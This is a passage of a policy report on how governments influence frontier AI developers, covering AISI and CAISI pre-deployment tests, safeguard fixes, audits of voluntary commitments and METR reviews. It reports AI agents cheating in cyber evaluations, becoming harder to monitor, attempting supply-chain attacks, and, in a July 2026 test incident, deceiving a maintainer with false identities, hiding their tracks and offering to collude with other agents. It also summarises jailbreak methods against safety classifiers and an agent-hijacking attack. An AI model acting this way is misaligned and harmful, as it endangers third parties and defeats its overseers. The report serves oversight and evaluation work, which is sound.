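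A ministry could require incident reporting or independent tests in its purchasing contracts without a new law, and a court could enforce those terms. But contracts bind only companies that want the business, and they normally cover only the product being sold. An ordinary contract for chatbots would not have obliged OpenAI to disclose what an internal research agent had done. To get that disclosure, a government would have to ask for it specifically and be a customer the company wanted to keep.

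The PM&C review instead recommended encouraging frontier companies to carry out research, training and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage" with them. A company with staff and data centres in a country has more to lose there, and officials can more easily take legal action against it. The parliamentary committee's proposal for early access to models trained in Australia follows the same logic.

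But investment also gives the company leverage over the government. Ministers who have promised jobs and data centres may hesitate to punish the firm that provides them. A developer can also avoid a condition on training by training elsewhere. Australia has given developers another reason to do so by ruling out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have made it easier to train models there on other people's work. That decision may well be fair to Australian writers and musicians, but it weakens any bargain that depends on attracting training runs.

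South Korea has more leverage because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and American developers cannot easily find other suppliers. But cutting off supplies would badly hurt Korean exporters and could start a trade dispute with Washington. A government might consider that in a grave emergency, but it would be unlikely to do so over a missing safety report.

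American policy also limits all six countries, because the White House may intervene over what allies see, as it did with Britain. If Australian law required an American developer to submit a model for independent checks while American officials wanted it kept in the United States, the company would probably side with its own government.

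## What government tests found and what companies changed

Government testers have found serious flaws in the safeguards of frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed many of them, in one case within a working day. These fixes show influence on the product, the middle of the five levels of power. But no government tester's finding is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. Nearly all the evidence comes from the UK institute, CAISI and the companies whose models they tested, and all of them choose what to publish.

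### How a pre-deployment test runs

The most detailed public accounts date from late 2024, when the UK institute and the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. In its first year the UK institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, as AISI explained. The Claude test, which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe in a technical report, went roughly like this:

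1. Anthropic gave both institutes access to an unreleased version for a "limited period".
2. Staff tried out their tasks on a practice set and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was.
3. They corrected the instructions and software, then ran the full set of tasks.
4. They reviewed the results and shared their first findings with Anthropic before the release.

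Many of the tasks treat the model as an agent. Software sends it a description of the task and the available tools, the model proposes an action, and the software carries it out on an isolated virtual computer and returns the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. In the American hacking test of o1, for example, the model could send up to 100 messages while looking for a hidden piece of text.

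OpenAI gave testers an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. Tool failures lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, so the testers had to adapt their software and run the full set of tasks again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The early version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one.

Tests like these tend to underestimate what models can do. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so an attacker with more money and patience might get further. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, two weeks of work on the software around one leading model raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

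Companies have also supplied "helpful-only" models, which are versions with safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that testers first develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against versions with more and more safeguards. They also use the unprotected model to see what a fully successful attack would extract.

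The tests have no pass mark. Both technical reports state that the results do not indicate whether the model is safe or appropriate for release, so a company that launches it is not going against an official judgment. Test methods also differ between countries. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the UK institute but objected to the lack of common standards between the institute and CAISI. The objection is reasonable, but it also gives companies an easy reason to discount results they dislike.

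The UK institute did not publish its biology results from either joint test, although the American institute published its own. The UK institute may well have had good security reasons, since details of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone cause harm. But outsiders can't check whether a company acted on unpublished findings. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 also doesn't show what companies changed after the tests.

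### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with several that were already public. Most of the differences were small.

| Task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
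| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The Claude figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and most of the o1 figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The two official accounts of o1 differ on one result, its score for apprentice-level hacking. The score is 36% in the summary and 46% in the technical report, where it equals the best comparison model's.

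These numbers are less precise than they look. In the first row, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. o1's score of 45% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points (√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40)), which measures how much the score might vary with a different selection of tasks. In the American scores, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts. On a single attempt, o1 averaged 35%.

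Still, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models could. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read its attempts to judge how realistic the tasks were, a review that would have been hard for OpenAI to arrange on its own.

In biology, the American institute tested Claude with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did much worse than human experts in most categories. With bioinformatics software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, which a developer would have missed by testing it only without tools.

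The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The British testers also got past the safeguards routinely. Anthropic received the institutes' findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and NIST describes no change that Anthropic made in between.

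The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, thought the results revealed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. But other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and a jailbreak is less dangerous when the model has limited abilities. Anthropic could reasonably have decided to release this model anyway. The poor safeguard result did not prevent the release, but we can't tell from this case what Anthropic would have done with a more dangerous model.

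### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies described flaws that the two institutes had found. Their accounts give the best public examples of government tests changing a product.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

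OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the system after its release, so the fix protected existing users and did not affect the decision to launch.

The UK institute began working on safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

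The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. One group of vulnerabilities let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded to some reports with engineering fixes and to others by retraining the classifiers, the AI filters that detect forbidden content. By the end, the institute thought OpenAI had substantially strengthened the full system. Finding a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, now set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably catch and ban a real attacker who tried it.

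Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Testers found they could get past one version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the text. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic fixed the flaw that allowed the false-review trick and improved its filters against the other methods.

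Anthropic made a much bigger change in response to one universal jailbreak, which disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's usual detection methods missed them. It restructured its safeguards to block the whole class of attack rather than that one example. This is probably the strongest public evidence of influence, since redesigning a system takes more work than patching it. But Anthropic did not say what the redesign cost or whether its staff had resisted the idea.

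The companies might have found many of these flaws anyway. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report weaknesses. OpenAI also says the UK institute's unusual access let it find some failures that would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. CAISI's attack is harder to dismiss because it required both conventional hacking skills and a good understanding of AI agents. Even if OpenAI would have found the flaws eventually, its users benefited from their earlier discovery.

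The officials' statements add little independent evidence. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The companies therefore decided which flaws the public heard about, and they have little reason to publicise any warnings they ignored.

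Both companies also had their own reasons to make these repairs, since no developer wants strangers to take over its customers' accounts or terrorists to get help from its chatbot. The tests helped OpenAI and Anthropic find problems they were already willing to fix, so the government needed no leverage to get them fixed.

### Two years of British results

By December 2025, the UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The institute's report was its first public account of the trends. The report combined results across models and did not name most of them.

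In late 2023 the models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later the best averaged 50%, and one model had completed expert-level tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. On simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would have to complete to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The institute had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted.

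Biology results were more worrying for public safety. Non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a workable version than people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Unlike a quiz, this kind of study measures what an ordinary person gains from a model, though writing good instructions is only part of making a biological weapon.

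The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In one comparison, an expert needed ten minutes to break one model's biological safeguards with a method that was already public. Breaking the safeguards of a second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. Ministers publicised this roughly 40-fold difference. In the UK government announcement, Narayan, the AI minister, said that officials worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used".

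The 40-fold figure is weak evidence of the institute's influence because it compares two unnamed models rather than one model before and after a test. The institute attributed progress to several steps companies had taken, including better safety training, extra monitoring and faster repair of jailbreaks.

Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and protection was usually much weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public hacking competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company put into them.

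The Trends Report describes large gains where companies invested heavily and little progress elsewhere. If voluntary testing gave the institute leverage over reluctant companies, one would expect the weakest systems to catch up. The institute may have helped the willing companies a great deal, but its findings did not bring the others up to the same standard.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two models released later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well ahead of both trends. A test report can therefore go out of date within months, and a company that repairs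 one model's safeguards soon has to protect a much more capable one.

### Mythos, GPT-5.5 and Astra

In 2026 UK AISI gave much of its attention to long, multi-step cyberattacks. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into stage by stage. In spring it found that Mythos Preview was much better at these attacks than earlier models, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack from start to finish.

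GPT-5.5 failed on another range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed at that point. The ranges also lack some defences of a real network, such as staff who notice an intruder, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions later reported that a Mythos model had completed the industrial range in about three of ten attempts, but it could not confirm the figure from the institute's own page.

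The institute also tested GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. As with Claude in 2024, this kind of weakness did not stop the company from selling the model.

It is often unclear which of these tests came before a release. The institute's list of publications explicitly describes one test as pre-release. That study, published in November 2025, examined whether an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 would act against its users' intentions. For Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the list gives the institute's main findings but not the test dates.

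The clearest public difference between a company's assessment and a government tester's concerned Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 and called better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

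On 28 September the UK institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks hide malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the targets were simulations of the people who maintain freely shared software.

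Both results can be correct. OpenAI had based its test on a real incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had worked hard to prevent a repeat. A model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct and still behave badly in an unfamiliar setting. OpenAI itself had added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September that observing no failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. This is a good argument for having outsiders design some of the tests.

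There is less sign that the British result changed anything. On 29 September, the day after the institute published it, OpenAI updated the system card with a section on "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI may have seen the result earlier and added protections, but the card's list of revisions up to that date includes no such change.

Testing is also getting harder. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, partly because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI released the model with more monitoring. UK AISI had examined in May how oversight might weaken as models became more capable, and a separate December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that frontier models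 were becoming harder to oversee. Testers who rely on a model's written reasoning will have a weaker basis for asking a company to change the model's behaviour.

### The institute's own incident

In July 2026 one of the UK institute's tests went badly wrong. Staff comparing two cyber ranges ran seven models through them a total of 122 times. They had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against malicious hacking to see the most the models could do.

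In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's, about a fifth of the 43 in which the institute used it.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created false identities to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look innocent. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer rejected the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

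Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. By then the agents had contacted real people. The institute had not set up live monitoring for the test, and it admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved.

Some instructions were also faulty and made the challenge appear unsolvable by the intended route. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. Staff had not told the agents to stay away from real people, assuming that models with safety training would not need the instruction. The institute could not establish whether the agents always identified their targets as real.

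Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models. That suspicion fits poorly with the institute's account, which is embarrassing to the institute.

The institute promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring that could block an agent, and checks that every task was solvable as intended. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

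The incident gave Anthropic and OpenAI useful warning of how their models might behave outside a test, but also a reason to be more careful about what they hand over. A developer may hesitate to supply an unprotected model to a tester who has lost control of one, and under a voluntary arrangement it can decline. The UK institute's access therefore depends partly on good security.

### No known delay

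The UK government claims that testing affects releases as well as safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's work "helps companies make risk‑aware deployment decisions", but names no decision that a company made differently as a result.

OpenAI delayed Astra in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. In August, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It then postponed parts of the release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against hacking.

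OpenAI attributed these delays to the incident and to its assessment that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. It did not mention a government test in its explanation. The episode shows that a frontier developer can wait when it thinks the danger is serious enough. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when the new safeguards were sufficient.

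The closest thing to an official delay was in June, when the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. But this was pressure from the president's staff, and there is no public record that a test result prompted it.

A government finding may have delayed a launch without the public knowing. Companies rarely announce their planned release dates, and one that postponed a model after a bad test could blame a technical problem. Testers may also have never found anything bad enough to justify a delay, in which case the lack of one is weak evidence about their influence.

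The fixes of 2025 reveal little about how companies would respond if government testers asked them to delay a launch. A day's engineering work costs OpenAI very little, and even Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards did not delay a launch, as far as anyone has disclosed. A two-month delay could give a rival the lead and cost a large developer billions of dollars in sales, so a company might accept every cheap recommendation for years and still refuse the first expensive one.

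## Audits of whether companies kept their voluntary promises

Frontier developers made two main sets of safety promises to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers who checked these promises found that companies had kept many of the easy and visible ones, such as describing what their models can do, but found much less evidence of good security or outside checks. At least three companies have since weakened their own safety policies.

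### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed up at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- test models for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
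- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety tests
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same subjects. But the July version applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time, so it did not cover the chatbots the first signatories were already selling.

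In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China and xAI, had agreed to a second set of promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

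The Seoul promises were more demanding than the loose Bletchley understanding on testing, and the deadline made one of them easy to check. But a company could change its approach if it published its reasons, and it could withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. It was still supposed to share more with "trusted actors" such as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that is the United States, so the text gave Britain no clear claim to see their models.

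### Scores for the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

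The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Small gaps mean little, since OpenAI led Anthropic by only 3.3 percentage points, the value of one indicator.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the individual results better. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

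Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through testing agreements they signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The promise alone apparently led to little sharing, since officials had to negotiate separate agreements a year later and did so with only two of the 16 companies.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. This matters most for the security of model weights, since a detailed description of the protections would help someone trying to steal them. Even so, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI published some information about their security without revealing much sensitive detail.

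The method can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies received full credit without making models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

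Some of the promises were so vague that nobody could say what would count as breaking them. For example, companies promised to work on "advancing privacy" without saying how much progress would be enough.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul promises led companies to write longer documents, known as frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the non-profit research group SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions.

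Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The study graded what the frameworks commit companies to, and how precisely, but did not check whether the companies complied. A careless company with a thorough document would therefore score higher than a careful one with a short document.

Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House promises | Strength of safety framework |
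|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

Framework scores are much lower mainly because the criteria are more demanding. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and accept that a young industry will fall short of practices that other industries took decades to develop. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

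The companies committed to almost no outside verification. All 12 scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Only OpenAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, described any outside check of whether their safeguards against misuse were adequate, and both left it optional. Commitments to procedural audits were stronger. G42 promised one every year and Anthropic one roughly every year, but Anthropic limited its audit to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an audit could confirm that staff had written the required reports about a model without assessing whether the model was safe.

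G42 came third overall, with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write its framework, which the study discloses.

Much of the wording would be too vague to audit, even with full access. Most companies set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, without giving a figure. No company stated how often a jailbreak could succeed before its safeguards counted as inadequate. Several said only that they "may" pause development in a dangerous situation, so they would keep that promise whether or not they paused.

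The requirement to publish a framework at all was much clearer, and six signatories had not met it when the study appeared: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of them had agreed to any penalty for failing to publish one.

### Two disputes that nobody could settle

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary promises were enough in view of this. According to its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", which did not address the earlier promises from Bletchley.

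A week after Seoul, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. The request was sensible because embarrassment is nearly the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, but naming a company might have made it less willing to cooperate while the institute was still negotiating. By the end of 2024, the institute had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The earlier lack of access may therefore have been a delay rather than a refusal, though this is unclear from the public record.

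The second dispute concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 without a model card, the document where developers normally report a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said this was because the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. It published a model card about three weeks later, which critics said had too little detail. In August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

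Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute. But the parliamentarians had complained mostly about what Google published and when, and saying that the checks took place does not address that complaint.

Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the Seoul text, which calls for companies to report publicly on their models but sets no deadline. The parliamentarians have the better argument about the text's purpose, because a safety report published weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

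No official body had the job of ruling on either dispute. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, explains why this matters using a test of accountability from political theory, which requires that an overseer be able to observe what a company does, make the company justify it, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Rost rated six ways of governing AI on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing", and gave the American regulator of medical devices the top mark for accountability, partly because it can recall a product. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers had the weakest institutional design of the six. These ratings are one analyst's judgments about whole systems, and they don't show which companies kept their promises. But the Gemini case illustrates the gap in accountability, since parliamentarians could observe a late report and ask for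 an explanation but could not make Google change anything.

### Promises that companies weakened

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that both had become weaker in places, without a clear explanation.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to have outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, published that August, xAI said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies also became something that xAI might do. The draft had contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the company removed. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI had also released it without a model card, despite promising in its framework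 to share test results.

The order of events looks bad for xAI but does not establish a motive. The February document was only a draft, and a company may have good reasons to drop a badly chosen threshold. However, xAI published no such reasons with the new version, although the Seoul text required companies to explain such changes.

Google DeepMind made its framework less precise. An earlier version set one threshold at AI that could, for example, double the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The newer version refers only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which is harder to test. It also replaces the names of three internal safety councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and it allows the company to consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors' models already pose.

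Comparing a model's risks with those of competitors' models makes some sense. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to build a certain weapon, withholding another one protects few people. But if several companies reason this way, once one developer releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can argue that its own poorly safeguarded model adds little danger, and a third can cite both. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar clauses.

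Anthropic made the most important change, and explained it best, when in February 2026 it removed its promise to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the revision as necessary flexibility. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had also criticised Anthropic for adding a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on how it uses its models internally.

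Anthropic's argument may be right, but it applied equally when the company made the promise. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, usually because competitors are close behind. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control, which made no exception for competitors' behavior. But the Seoul text let companies change their approach if they gave reasons, and Anthropic gave them at length. A company can therefore abandon the most demanding part of a voluntary promise and still reasonably claim to have followed the rules.

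### What companies would have done anyway

Companies would probably have done some of what they promised anyway. Every company in the White House study reported its models' capabilities, for example, and developers want customers to know what their products can do. OpenAI tested GPT-4 at length before it made any promises to the White House.

The scores also suggest that many companies signed up to what suited them. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubted that the first group's two extra months explained the difference, and thought it more likely that the commitments already fitted that group's business better. They recommended that companies publish what they had changed because of a promise, which would have made this explanation much easier to judge.

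The Seoul frameworks offer better evidence that a promise can change behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the summit, so signing does little to explain why they published. The other nine companies in SaferAI's study published theirs afterwards, and some might never have done so without a public deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, did not sign and had not published a framework. But the comparison is rough, because companies willing to write a framework were more likely to sign, and a European law was coming. The nine later frameworks had a median score of only 16%. Governments seem to have obtained documents from companies that would not otherwise have written them, which is modest leverage.

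Companies also sometimes take expensive precautions that they did not promise to any government. Amodei listed some that Anthropic had taken, including a delay to its Mythos model and strict filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz accepted that these steps had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations had compelled it to take several of them. An auditor who found such a precaution could easily attribute it to a promise that had little to do with it.

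### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor with access to a company's internal documents can avoid some of these problems. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done more of this work in public than anyone else. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first assessment of harm from its models' own misbehaviour, and was published with an independent review by METR. In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot examining the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

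Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a longer assessment published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. It argues that the company's models probably did not have strong hidden abilities and were very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected everything they did. According to the report, if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent some of the worst outcomes.

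Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

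That is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees" suggests. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities weakens as models improve, and by 2026 they were improving quickly. A company that relies on it needs a better argument before its next big advance.

The review also shows that public documents can mislead. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that had been left out of the public version and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Both scoring studies relied on public documents, so they would have missed this.

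For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after its comments. On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for later work. According to a Japanese news report, six METR staff would get almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

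But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential facts, and soon used it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since a faster race would be dangerous. Still, the public has to trust METR's judgment, even though METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

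METR has disagreed with Anthropic in its reviews of the company's risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low, but judged that the company's July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous report, so reviewers have to check whether the threshold has changed as well as whether a model has crossed it.

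Reviews like these can make a company argue more carefully, and perhaps monitor its models better. But METR cannot make Anthropic act on them, and it can see inside only companies that give it access. xAI, whose framework scored 5% for its measures to reduce risk, did not take part in the early 2026 pilot.

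## The American export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked Anthropic to withdraw a newly released model. Anthropic refused, and within hours the Commerce Department forced the model off the market with an export order. The department acted under a 2018 trade law, not under any testing agreement. Anthropic resumed selling the model within three weeks, after changing its safeguards and promising closer cooperation.

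### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the models to find and repair software flaws (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

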